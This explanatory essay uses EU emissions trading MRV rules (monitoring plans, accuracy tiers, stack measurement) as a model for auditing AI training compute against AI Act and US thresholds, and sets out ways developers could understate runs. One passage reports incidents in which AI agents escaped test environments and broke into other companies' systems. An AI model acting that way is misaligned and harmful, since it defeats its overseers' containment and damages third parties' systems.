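# Greenhouse gas monitoring, reporting and verification as a model for auditing AI training compute

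## Emissions reports and training compute reports

Monitoring, reporting and verification (MRV) rules require a firm to measure its greenhouse gas emissions, report them to a regulator and have the figure independently checked. Carbon taxes and emissions trading systems depend on MRV because both charge firms by the tonne. More recently, lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have attached duties to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, which developers also calculate themselves. An AI developer close to a legal threshold has a reason to underreport, as does the owner of a power station. Emissions regulators have dealt with this incentive for two decades, so anyone who wants to audit training compute can study both their methods and how firms have evaded them.

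### How the EU's emissions trading system works

In an emissions trading system, a regulator caps the total emissions of the firms it covers and issues allowances up to the cap. An allowance is a tradable permit to emit one tonne of CO2-equivalent, meaning a tonne of carbon dioxide or the amount of another greenhouse gas with the same warming effect. Each firm must later surrender allowances equal to its verified emissions. Firms that can cut emissions cheaply can sell their spare allowances to firms for which cuts would cost more. *Insights on Monitoring, Reporting, and Verification in Carbon Pricing* (Dünnenberger, Astrera et al., 2026) cites World Bank figures showing that 80 carbon taxes, trading systems and similar instruments covered roughly 28% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions by early 2025. The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) started in 2005.

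A plant's operator (the firm that runs the plant and must report its emissions) has a motive to underreport because it needs an allowance for each tonne it reports. If a plant emits 500,000 tonnes in a year and its operator reports 480,000, the operator saves €1.4 million at an assumed price of €70 per allowance. Underreporting also means that actual emissions can exceed the cap while reported emissions stay within it.

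The European Commission's *EU ETS Monitoring and Reporting* (2022) explains that an operator needs a greenhouse gas permit before its plant emits anything, and that to get one it must write a monitoring plan setting out how it will determine its emissions. The regulator must approve the plan. The operator then monitors emissions according to the plan from 1 January to 31 December. For a plant that burns coal or gas, this usually means calculating emissions from the quantity of fuel and factors for its energy and carbon content. After the year ends, the operator writes an annual emissions report, a verifier examines it, and the operator submits the verified version by 31 March. The operator must surrender its allowances by 30 September, a deadline that was 30 April until a 2023 amendment of the ETS Directive. It keeps its records for at least ten years.

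Under Article 16 of the ETS Directive, an operator that surrenders too few allowances must pay €100 for each missing tonne, adjusted for inflation since 2013, and still owes the allowances. This penalty is automatic, but in *Nordzucker* (2015) the EU's Court of Justice held that it does not apply to an operator that surrendered enough allowances to match its verified report, even if the regulator discovers after the deadline that the report was too low. Each member state sets its own penalty for that case. The system's harshest automatic penalty therefore falls on firms that report honestly but surrender too few allowances, and the system depends heavily on the quality of verification before the deadline.

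Four parties share the work:

- The **operator** drafts the monitoring plan, monitors, reports and surrenders allowances.
- The **verifier**, an independent body that the operator hires, examines the annual report and gives an opinion on it.
- The **national accreditation body** attests that the verifier is competent and impartial, and keeps it under surveillance afterwards.
- The **regulator** (in EU terms the "competent authority" of each member state) approves the plan, issues the permit, and carries out spot checks and inspections. It either accepts the report or prescribes an emissions figure of its own.

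The Commission hosts the registry, which works much like an online bank account. It records each operator's verified emissions and the allowances the operator has received, traded and surrendered.

People often confuse allowances with offset credits. The regulator creates allowances, and the operator has to show what it actually emitted. An offset credit comes from a project, such as a protected forest, whose owner claims that it lowered emissions below what would have happened otherwise. That baseline cannot be measured, and many of the best-known offset scandals began with claims about it. Training compute is like the operator's emissions in this respect, because it consists of operations that the chips actually performed.

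### Training compute and the laws that use it

Engineers count training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. FLOP/s, with the stroke, denotes a rate per second. In a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend that regulators rely mainly on a hardware-based estimate, which multiplies four numbers:

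$$C = N \times H \times L \times U$$

Here *N* is the number of chips, *H* is each chip's theoretical peak rate, *L* is the length of the training run in seconds, and *U* is the utilisation, meaning the share of the peak rate that the run achieves. Utilisation is typically between 20% and 60% for language models, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or the results of earlier steps. The paper stresses that the product is an approximation, however carefully a developer computes it.

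The EU AI Act uses training compute as an imperfect stand-in for how capable, and therefore how risky, a model is. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 52, the developer ("provider" in the Act) must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and supply the information that demonstrates this. With the notification, it may argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though it meets the threshold. If that argument fails, the developer must evaluate the model, mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft and attack.

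Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models above and below the threshold to keep technical documentation, with an exception for open-source models below it. Annex XI lists the required contents, including the computational resources used in training, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can see the documentation on request.

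Applying the two-week rule requires deciding when a developer knows that a model will cross the threshold. Emissions law does not face this question, because an emissions report always covers a finished year. Erben and colleagues consider six possible moments, from infrastructure planning, three to twelve months before training, to the end of the run. They choose the moment when the developer commits its chips to the main training run, at most about two weeks before the run starts. By then the developer has a firm estimate of the compute but has not yet used most of it, so on this reading the first figure the Commission receives for a model is a forecast.

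California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, both set a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. SB 53 requires developers above the threshold to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model, and those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a safety framework. Under SB 53, developers calculate their own training compute and decide whether the law applies to them, and they do not have to file the figure.

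All three laws use a threshold where the EU ETS uses a price, which changes who has a motive to cheat. Under the EU ETS, an operator saves money on every tonne it omits. Under the EU presumption, a developer that used 5 × 10^25 FLOP gains nothing by reporting 4 × 10^25, because both figures are over the threshold. It would have to hide four-fifths of the run to get under the threshold, while a developer that used 1.1 × 10^25 would have to hide only about a tenth.

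### An invented run just below the line

Suppose a developer trains a model for 16 days on 16,000 chips, each with a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP/s, at 40% utilisation. The cluster's peak rate is 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s, so at 40% utilisation it achieves 6.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Sixteen days is 1,382,400 seconds, so the run uses about 8.85 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 11.5% below the EU threshold.

The hardware is realistic. Nvidia's H100 chip peaks at close to 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format common in training, and Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 H100s. Meta's run was much longer, though, and used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

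If the figures are true, this developer does not have to notify the Commission on grounds of compute. Unless the open-source exception applies, it records 8.85 × 10^24 FLOP in its documentation, and the AI Office sees the figure only on request. But the run would cross the threshold if it lasted a little more than 18 days, or within the same 16 days at a utilisation of 45.2%. Over the usual range for utilisation, from 20% to 60%, the same chips running for the same period would give between 4.4 × 10^24 and 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP. An outsider who knew only the number of chips and the dates of the run therefore could not tell whether it had crossed the threshold.

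### Enforcement in late 2026

Developers have owed these duties to the EU since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, its powers include requesting information, accessing a model to evaluate it, ordering developers to mitigate risks, fining them up to 3% of global annual turnover, and restricting or recalling a model. The AI Office says it prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and to use the formal powers when the dialogues are not enough.

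The European Commission used the first of these powers within the month. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set of questions concerned security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Another set went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

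The requests may not have been legally binding, although Mondaq describes them that way. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they went out on 24 August under the title "Simple request for information", and the Commission distinguishes simple requests from requests by formal decision. The label may matter less than it appears to, because the Act as adopted in 2024 allows a fine for a model developer that fails to comply with an information request or answers misleadingly.

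Neither Mondaq's description nor Commissioner Henna Virkkunen's account to journalists in November mentions a question about training compute. She spoke mainly about incidents in which AI agents had escaped their test environments and broken into other companies' systems. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the AI Office was still analysing the first answers when it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November. Developers must report such incidents, and Virkkunen said they had, but she conceded that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. The Commission had found no breach of the Act and imposed no sanction when Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* covered its demands for details from the two companies.

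For compute, the Commission is at least as dependent on what developers tell it. Under the AI Act, no accredited verifier checks a developer's figure before it reaches the AI Office, so the Office would have to do any checking itself. The policy organisation Pour Demain, whose findings appear in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, judged the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain also joined an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The signatories object that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and want the EU to build the capacity to verify them, giving compute use as an example.

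### Understated runs and undeclared runs

A developer can evade a compute threshold by declaring a run but understating its compute, or by not declaring the run. Erben and colleagues distinguish these because they call for different remedies.

Suppose the invented cluster trained for 20 days, using 1.11 × 10^25 FLOP, but the developer's documentation says 16 days. That understates the run by a fifth and puts it below the threshold. The regulator at least has a document to test. It can ask for the logs, compare the figure with an estimate based on the model's size and the amount of training data, or check electricity consumption and the cloud provider's bills. These comparisons are good at catching large lies, but they would miss this one. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than tenfold between two estimates as evidence of non-compliance, and they note that honest estimates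 by different methods can differ by a factor of two. To catch the false 16 days, someone would have to check when the run started and ended.

Now suppose the developer trains the model in a rented data centre abroad and tells the Commission nothing. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) uses "verification" to mean the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. Here the regulator does not know that there is an action to attest to, so checking reports, however carefully, will not help. The regulator has to find out who controls enough chips for a run of this size, for instance from cloud companies' customer records or a register of large clusters, and then ask what those chips were used for.

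The EU ETS deals with undeclared emitters largely by requiring each installation to have a permit before it operates, and a steelworks is hard to hide. The AI Act requires no permit for training, and a training run is easier to hide. It ends within weeks or months, around 75% of data centres are outside Europe according to an estimate cited by Erben and colleagues, and the finished model contains no record of how many operations were used to train it.

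### Christoph's tradable compute permits

Joel Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) borrows from carbon markets more directly than any other proposal so far. Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, proposes that a regulator define which training runs are high-stakes, cap the total compute available for them in a given period, and require developers to hold tradable permits for what they use. Independent evaluations would set a risk multiplier for each developer, so that one with strong safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run. With hypothetical multipliers of 0.8 and 1.5, the run above would need permits for 7.1 × 10^24 and 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP respectively. Random audits and escalating penalties would enforce the scheme and are meant to make compliance cheaper than evasion. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) also proposes a trading system,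 but for the compute used to run AI models, and chiefly to save energy and help smaller companies and academics.

Christoph's case depends on compute being easy to verify. He argues that cloud companies already log and bill it by the hour, and that a regulator could check it much as one measures carbon at the smokestack. This oversimplifies carbon monitoring, since most operators that burn fuel calculate their emissions rather than measuring them at the stack. He also doesn't address who keeps the logs. A cloud company has no obvious reason to falsify a customer's bill, but some developers own their data centres or belong to the same group as their cloud provider. He does concede that compute is not itself harm, that developers might split their workloads to stay below a threshold, and that the monitoring could turn into government surveillance of private research.

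His permits would bring back the operator's motive to underreport. Once a run counted as high-stakes, each operation would cost its developer something, so even a developer far above any threshold would gain by reporting less compute. Developers would also have a reason to manipulate the multiplier. Such a scheme would therefore need stricter audits than the present laws do.

Emissions audits do not require emissions trading. Dünnenberger and colleagues advise governments that are setting up a carbon market to begin with mandatory reporting and to price emissions only once they have two or three years of data. A regulator of training compute could require reporting, with approved plans and independent verifiers, without ever putting a price on compute.

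## Monitoring plans and accuracy tiers

The regulator approves the monitoring plan in advance, so an operator cannot wait to see its meter readings before deciding how to calculate its emissions. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018), better known as the Monitoring and Reporting Regulation, sets the requirements for the plan. The European Commission amended the regulation in 2023 and 2024. The Commission's guide *The Monitoring and Reporting Regulation* (2025), which has no legal force, compares the plan to a recipe that new staff should be able to follow straight away. The verifier later judges the emissions report against the plan.

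### What goes into a plan

The operator starts by drawing the boundary of the installation and listing every source of emissions inside it. Each fuel or raw material that produces emissions is called a source stream. For each one, the plan lists the meter or invoices that supply the quantity, and the formula and factors that convert it into tonnes of CO2. It also describes how data gets from the meter to the annual report, including who reads the meter, where the reading goes, who does the calculation and who checks it.

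The operator submits two supporting documents with the plan. An uncertainty assessment shows that the operator's meters are accurate enough. A risk assessment estimates, for each step in the data flow, how likely a mistake is and how much it would distort the annual figure. Where the risk is high, the operator has to add controls, such as having a second person check each entry.

Some details change too often for a regulator to approve each change. Operators put these into written procedures for tasks such as calibrating meters and training staff. The plan summarises each procedure and names the post responsible for it, rather than the person, so that a resignation doesn't force an update. The regulator can ask for the full text, but the operator may change it without permission as long as the summary remains true. The guide gives the example of a plant that burns many kinds of waste. The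 operator has a procedure for checking every delivery against limits on its type, energy content and moisture, so it doesn't have to amend the plan for each new kind. The operator stores anything outside those limits until it has worked out the factors for calculating emissions.

### How accurate the measurements must be

The regulation demands the most accurate monitoring where emissions are largest. It sorts installations into three categories by their average annual emissions:

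| Category | Tonnes of CO2-equivalent per year | Required tier for major source streams | Reduction available if that tier costs too much | Improvement report due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Up to 50,000 | A lower set of minimum tiers | Up to two tiers | Every 5 years |
| B | Over 50,000, up to 500,000 | Highest | Up to two tiers | Every 3 years |
| C | Over 500,000 | Highest | One tier | Every 2 years |

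Within each installation, the operator also sorts its source streams by size. It may class the smallest as de minimis if together they account for less than 1,000 tonnes a year, or less than 2% of the total up to a ceiling of 20,000 tonnes, whichever is greater. A cautious estimate is enough for these, unless the operator can reach a tier without extra effort. Minor source streams may together account for 5,000 tonnes, or 10% up to a ceiling of 100,000 tonnes, and all other streams are classed as major.

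A tier is a prescribed level of accuracy for one input to the calculation. For the quantity of fuel burnt over a full year, tier 1 permits an uncertainty of ±7.5%, tier 2 ±5%, tier 3 ±2.5% and tier 4 ±1.5%. An uncertainty of ±1.5% means the true quantity lies within 1.5% of the measured one with 95% confidence. The limits are looser for gas burnt in flares, where the strictest tier permits ±7.5%. Other inputs, such as a fuel's energy content, have their own tiers, which range from using standard values to laboratory analysis.

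The plant from the earlier example, which emits 500,000 tonnes a year, is at the very top of category B. If it burns only natural gas and its gas meter just meets tier 4, the error in the fuel quantity alone could put its true emissions 7,500 tonnes above or below the calculated figure. At €80 per allowance, the fixed price that the regulation uses for cost comparisons, those tonnes are worth €600,000. If the meter just meets tier 2, the possible error is 25,000 tonnes, or €2 million.

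A more accurate meter makes a false report harder for an operator to explain away. Suppose the operator reports 480,000 tonnes and the gas supplier's invoices point to 500,000. The operator could blame measurement error for the gap if it used the tier 2 meter, but not if it used the tier 4 meter.

### When accuracy costs too much

An operator can ask for a lower tier if the required one is technically infeasible or unreasonably expensive. The regulation treats the cost of an improvement as reasonable if

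$$K < P \times A \times (u_1 - u_2)$$

Here *K* is the extra cost per year, *P* is the fixed price of €80, *A* is the source stream's average annual emissions over the last three years, *u*₁ is the current uncertainty, and *u*₂ is the uncertainty limit of the tier that the operator would reach. Improvements always count as reasonable if they cost no more than €4,000 a year in total, or €1,000 at installations that emit less than 25,000 tonnes.

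In an example from the European Commission's guide, an operator must replace the meter for a source stream that emits 120,000 tonnes a year. One model costs €40,000 and has an uncertainty of 2.8%, which meets tier 2, and another costs €70,000 and meets tier 3. Over a five-year life, the better meter costs an extra €6,000 a year. The annual benefit is 0.3% of 120,000 tonnes at €80 a tonne, or €28,800, so the regulator can insist on the better meter. By the same arithmetic, the operator could refuse it if the source stream emitted less than 25,000 tonnes a year.

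For the 500,000-tonne plant, moving from the limit of tier 2 to tier 4 would have a calculated benefit of €1.4 million a year, far more than a gas meter costs. The formula estimates the monetary value of accuracy to the trading system as a whole. The operator would not save this money, and a more accurate meter might even raise its bill.

An operator using a lower tier than required must, in its periodic improvement report, either give a timetable for reaching the required tier or show that the tier is still infeasible or too expensive. It must also respond to any improvements the verifier recommends, normally by 30 June of the same year.

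If an operator cannot meet even tier 1 for a major or minor source stream, and measuring emissions in the stack would not solve the problem, it can propose a fall-back method. The uncertainty of the whole installation's emissions must then stay below 7.5% for category A installations, 5% for category B and 2.5% for category C. The operator has to prove this every year with a full uncertainty assessment. The guide suggests the method for a kiln that burns electronic scrap, because the scrap varies widely in composition.

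### A monitoring plan for the invented run

Erben and colleagues list five kinds of record that a developer should be ready to give a regulator:

- the clusters it used for each phase of training
- the utilisation it achieved
- its method of estimating compute, with the assumptions behind it
- how long training lasted
- the model's architecture, including the number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets) and which of them are active at a time

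These records cover most of what the calculation needs. However, a developer could assemble them after the run and choose the assumptions that gave the most convenient answer. A monitoring plan would commit it to a method before the run started. The list also lacks internal controls and named responsibilities, which a compute plan could copy from the EU ETS. A draft for the invented run of 16,000 chips over 16 days might look like this:

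| Part of the plan | Gas-fired power station | Invented training run |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Every boiler and turbine on the site | Every cluster and phase of training that contributes to the model |
| Source streams | Natural gas; diesel for the emergency generator | The main run; later fine-tuning |
| Instruments | Gas meter; diesel invoices | Logs of chips and running time; software that records utilisation |
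| Calculation | Fuel quantity multiplied by its energy content and emission factor | Chips × peak rate × seconds × utilisation, with a second estimate from the model's size and training data |
| Uncertainty assessment | Error of the meter and its calibration | Error of each of the four factors |
| Controls | A second employee checks the readings | An employee outside the training team checks the logs |
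| Responsible post | Environmental officer | Head of computing infrastructure |
| Written procedures | Calibration and maintenance | Restarts, failed chips and lost logs |

Utilisation would need the most attention. A developer can count its chips, look up their peak rate and log the running time. If it gets those three right, any percentage error in utilisation causes the same percentage error in the compute estimate.

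The plan would also have to use utilisation and running time figures that cover the same period. Suppose the chips stood idle for a tenth of the 16 days because of faults and restarts. The developer would get the right answer by counting all 16 days and using the average utilisation over the whole period, idle time included, or by counting only the 14.4 days of activity and using the higher utilisation achieved on those days. But if it combined the 14.4 days with the lower average, it would deduct the idle time twice and understate the run by 10%. An outsider who saw only the final figure could not detect the error.

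Software that records utilisation would be harder to check than a power station's gas meter. National law on measuring instruments already covers many gas meters, and their operators can adopt the maximum error that the law permits. No such legal standard exists for the software, so a developer might have to test it on a calculation with a known number of operations, much as an engineer calibrates a meter against a reference.

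### The Commission's 30% margin

In July 2025, the European Commission (2025) issued guidelines on general-purpose AI models with an annex on training compute. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, developers may track their chip use or work from the model's architecture, as long as the estimate is accurate to within 30%. Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* gives the same figure and adds that developers must keep a record of their method. In emissions monitoring, even a small installation using the fall-back method must keep the uncertainty of its total emissions to 7.5%, a quarter of the margin allowed for training compute.

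The margin is wide because current estimation methods are imprecise. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates, one in each pair based on hardware and the other on the model's arithmetic, and found that the two methods differ by a factor of about 1.4. Two estimates that are both within 30% of the truth can differ by a factor of up to 1.86 if one is too high and the other too low.

But a margin of plus or minus 30% is too wide for the hypothetical training run. Its estimate of 8.85 × 10^24 FLOP gives a range from 6.2 × 10^24 to 1.15 × 10^25, and the upper bound is over the EU threshold. The developer could therefore meet the accuracy standard and still record a figure below the threshold for a model that had crossed it.

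How much accuracy a run needs depends on its distance from the threshold. If *C* is the reported compute and *T* the threshold, a margin of error *u* leaves no doubt about which side the run is on when

$$u < \frac{T}{C} - 1 \quad \text{(for } C < T\text{)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad u < 1 - \frac{T}{C} \quad \text{(for } C > T\text{)}$$

For the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, this gives:

| Reported compute (FLOP) | Margin must be smaller than |
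|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 | 100% |
| 8.85 × 10^24 (the invented run) | 13% |
| 9.8 × 10^24 | 2% |
| 1.1 × 10^25 | 9% |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 74% |

If reports are accurate to within 30%, a figure below about 7.7 × 10^24 or above 1.43 × 10^25 is enough to show which side of the 10^25 threshold the true value is on. Between those figures, the true value could be on either side. This uncertainty matters mainly for reports below the threshold, because a developer that reports more than 10^25 has already accepted that the presumption applies.

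### Tightening accuracy near a threshold

This is a good reason not to copy the EU ETS categories. Under a carbon price, a 1% error at a plant that emits five million tonnes is worth ten times as much as the same error at a plant that emits 500,000, so larger emitters should meet stricter accuracy requirements. Under a compute threshold, a 30% error in Meta's figure for Llama would change none of Meta's duties, while a 15% error in the figure for the invented run could change most of its developer's duties. Accuracy requirements should therefore tighten as a run approaches a threshold. Grading accuracy by size would make sense only if each operation had a price, as in Christoph's tradable permits.

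A regulator would have to watch more than one threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* uses 10^23 FLOP, together with the ability to generate language, images or video, to help identify general-purpose models. A rough estimate is enough to show that a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP is over the EU threshold, but its developer would need a margin of error below 11% to show it was under the 10^26 threshold in California and New York.

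The exemptions for small source streams would also need care. If the hypothetical developer added fine-tuning that made up 10% of its total compute, it could class that phase as minor under the EU ETS percentage limits, even though the fine-tuning would raise the total to 9.83 × 10^24 FLOP, less than 2% below the threshold.

A developer has to commit to a level of accuracy before the run, when it can only forecast the compute. Operators of new or expanded plants have the same problem, and the EU ETS requires them to base their category on a conservative estimate of future emissions. A developer could likewise use the upper end of its forecast. If it later extended the run and came close to a threshold, it would have to revise its plan.

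A simpler rule would be to count the upper end of the developer's own margin. With a 30% margin, the invented run would count as 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer would have to notify the Commission. If the developer kept better logs and cut the margin to 10%, the run would count as 9.7 × 10^24 and stay below the threshold. Developers would pay for accuracy only when it was worth it to them. The regulator would not need a test of unreasonable cost, which would be difficult to design anyway without a price per operation. But a developer whose poor records left a 30% margin would in effect face a threshold of 7.7 × 10^24, and the Commission might need a change in the law to impose that.

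### Whether plans can keep up with training methods

The main objection to approved plans is that training methods change faster than a regulator can approve new plans. Erben and colleagues admit that they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier. During that year, several companies released reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and only the Chinese developer DeepSeek published much about how it trained its own.

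Power stations and factories change too, and the EU ETS has rules for updating their monitoring plans. According to the European Commission's guide, only significant changes to a plan need fresh approval. These include a new source stream, a different tier, a switch between calculating emissions and measuring them in the stack, and a new sampling or calibration method that directly affects accuracy. The regulator may let operators notify it of smaller changes once a year, by 31 December.

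Better Regulation's *Article 16 Implementation and record-keeping of modifications* allows an operator to use a changed monitoring plan before the regulator approves it if the operator can reasonably assume that the changes are not significant, or if the old plan would leave some emissions out. In case of doubt, the operator must monitor under both plans until the regulator decides.

Three changes to the invented run show how these rules might work for compute:

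- **More training data.** The run lasts longer, but the method of counting stays the same. The plan needs no change unless the new total comes close to a threshold.
- **A switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers.** This roughly doubles the peak rate of an H100. If the developer kept the old peak rate in its formula and utilisation stayed at 40%, it would count only half the operations. The change is significant and needs approval.
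- **An added phase of reinforcement learning**, in which the model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. This resembles a new source stream, so it needs approval, but the old plan would leave its operations out. The developer could start the phase and count it under the new plan immediately.

The developer could keep training while it waited in all of these cases. Monitoring under two plans would also be easier than at a power station, which cannot go back and meter gas it has already burnt. A developer can apply a second formula to the same logs months later if it kept them. A compute plan should therefore be strictest about which data the developer records and stores, and can be more flexible about the formula.

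The objection is stronger on timing. A power station may use one plan for years, whereas the invented run would end in 16 days, quite possibly before the regulator decided. If the regulator then rejected the method, the developer could recalculate its compute, but it might already have released the model without the evaluations that the AI Act requires above the threshold. A regulator could reduce this risk by approving one plan for each developer and cluster, with a short annex for each run, so that most of the method was already approved when training began.

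The change rules help little when a new technique makes it unclear which operations count. Erben and colleagues identify distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs, as a case that needs separate treatment. A developer could monitor both models perfectly and still not know whether to add the teacher's compute to the student's.

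## Calculating a quantity and measuring it directly

An operator can calculate its emissions from the fuel and materials it uses, or it can measure the greenhouse gas as it leaves through the stack. Similarly, an AI developer can calculate its training compute from the model's design and training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. Comparing the two results is a good way to find mistakes, but it offers little protection against false reports when the developer supplies both figures.

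### Calculating emissions from fuel and materials

For most fuels, an operator in the EU ETS multiplies four numbers:

$$\text{Emissions} = FQ \times NCV \times EF \times OF$$

*FQ* is the quantity of fuel, *NCV* is its net calorific value (the energy in each unit of fuel), *EF* is the emission factor (the CO2 released per unit of energy), and *OF* is the oxidation factor (the share of the carbon that burns). Suppose a power station burns 248 million cubic metres of natural gas with a net calorific value of 36 terajoules per million cubic metres and an emission factor of 56.1 tonnes of CO2 per terajoule. If all the carbon burns, the station emits about 500,000 tonnes of CO2. At a coal plant where 1% of the carbon stays in the ash, the oxidation factor would be 0.99.

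This formula doesn't suit a steelworks, because some of the carbon ends up in the steel. The European Commission's general guide recommends a mass balance for such sites. The operator adds up the carbon in everything that enters, subtracts the carbon in the products and waste that leave, and multiplies the remainder by 3.664 to convert it to CO2. Suppose an electric steel furnace takes in scrap containing 200 tonnes of carbon, pig iron containing 400 and coal containing 1,800, and its steel and slag contain 150. The remaining 2,250 tonnes of carbon have become 8,244 tonnes of CO2.

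### Measuring emissions in the stack

A continuous emission measurement system uses one instrument to measure the concentration of CO2 in the stack and another to measure the flow of gas. The operator multiplies the two measurements for each hour and adds up the hourly results for the year. If each cubic metre of gas contains 200 grams of CO2 and a million cubic metres pass in an hour, the plant emits 200 tonnes in that hour.

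Direct measurement works well for plants that burn many kinds of waste, because the operator doesn't need to know what it burnt. The EU also requires it for nitrous oxide from nitric acid plants, where the quantity of raw material doesn't determine the amount of gas. It is difficult to use at sites with many stacks, and it misses gas that leaks out elsewhere.

Errors in concentration and flow both affect the result. In its guidance on stack measurement, the European Commission (2021) combines them as follows:

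$$u_{\text{emissions}} = \sqrt{u_{\text{concentration}}^2 + u_{\text{flow}}^2}$$

If the uncertainty is 1.5% in the concentration and 2% in the flow, it is 2.5% in the emissions, which is the limit for the strictest tier.

An accredited laboratory calibrates the concentration instrument, and at least once a year competent staff compare it with a standard reference method. Between these comparisons, the operator monitors the instrument for drift. These checks follow EN 14181, a European standard that engineers use mainly for air pollutants such as nitrogen oxides. The standard doesn't cover the flow measurement, for which the EU has only more general calibration rules.

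Most large coal-fired power plants in the United States measure their CO2 in the stack under federal rules known as 40 CFR Part 75. The operator checks the concentration instrument against gases of known composition every day, and at three different concentrations every quarter. Once or twice a year, a test team brings its own equipment and takes at least nine readings alongside the plant's. The team then calculates the relative accuracy:

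$$RA = \frac{|\bar{d}| + |cc|}{\overline{RM}} \times 100\%$$

Here *d̄* is the average difference between the two sets of readings, *cc* is an allowance for how much the differences vary, and *RM* with a bar is the team's average reading. If the team finds 12% CO2 on average, with an average difference of 0.3 percentage points and an allowance of 0.2, the relative accuracy is 4.2%. The instrument passes if its relative accuracy is 10% or less. If it is 7.5% or less, the operator can wait a year instead of six months before the next test.

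The flow monitor has to pass a similar test. If it reads systematically low, the operator must scale up its later readings, but the operator is not allowed to scale them down if it reads high.

In the EU, an operator that measures its emissions must also calculate them for the same year. Better Regulation's *Article 46 Corroborating with calculation of emissions* lists two exceptions: nitrous oxide from nitric acid production and gases sent to CO2 transport or storage. The calculation does not have to meet any accuracy tier. It could reveal a broken instrument or a forgotten stack, but it is unlikely to reveal an error of a few per cent.

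The two figures may also share an input. The European Commission lets an operator derive the gas flow from its records of fuel, air and other materials instead of using a flow meter. If those fuel records are wrong, the measured and calculated figures could both be wrong in the same direction.

### Comparisons at the same power plants

US government agencies publish both kinds of figures for the same power plants, so the two can be compared. Ackerman and Sundquist (2008) did this for 2004 in *Comparison of Two U.S. Power-Plant Carbon Dioxide Emissions Data Sets*. The Energy Information Administration had calculated emissions from fuel consumption, while the Environmental Protection Agency's database relied partly on stack measurements. The national totals differed by only 3.5%, but the average absolute difference per plant was 16.9%. The choice between fuel records and stack data explained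 part of the plant-level difference. The agencies also treated some plants differently, notably those burning biomass and other unconventional fuels.

Quick (2014) used a more uniform sample in *Carbon dioxide emission tallies for 210 U.S. coal-fired power plants*. In the data for 2009, the two methods' results for individual plants varied by ±10.8%. Quick judged the fuel calculation more accurate, with a minimum error of ±1.6% for the average plant. The differences varied with the method testers had used to certify the flow monitors, which suggests that flow measurement was a major source of error in the stack measurements.

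Gurney and colleagues (2016) found a similar pattern in *Bias present in US federal agency power plant CO2 emissions data*. At nearly half of the plants, the monthly figures for 2009 differed by more than about 6%, and at about a fifth they differed by more than about 13%, but the differences largely cancelled out nationally. China's national trading system relies on calculation, but its environment ministry began trials of stack measurement in 2021.

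Direct measurement is therefore not automatically better than calculation, even with daily checks and an outside test team. The difference between national totals and individual plants also matters for training compute. Random errors have a limited effect on an emissions cap, because overestimates at some plants offset underestimates at others. But under a compute threshold, an error in one developer's figure can change that developer's duties, and other developers' errors don't offset it.

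### Two ways to count a training run

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines give formulas for two common methods. The first is the parameter-based count. For a dense language model, which uses all its parameters for every piece of text, it is approximately

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

*P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens, the words or parts of words that the model processes. For each token, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. In one of the Commission's examples, a model has 3.8 billion parameters and is trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

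Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some parameters are active for each token. Erben and colleagues say that a developer should count only the active parameters. The choice of which parameters to count can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. According to DeepSeek's published figures, its V3 model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP with the active parameters, which is below the EU threshold. With all the parameters it gives 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is eighteen times as much and above the threshold.

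The second method is the hardware-based estimate, which multiplies the number of chips by their peak rate, running time and utilisation. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer can estimate each period separately and add the results.

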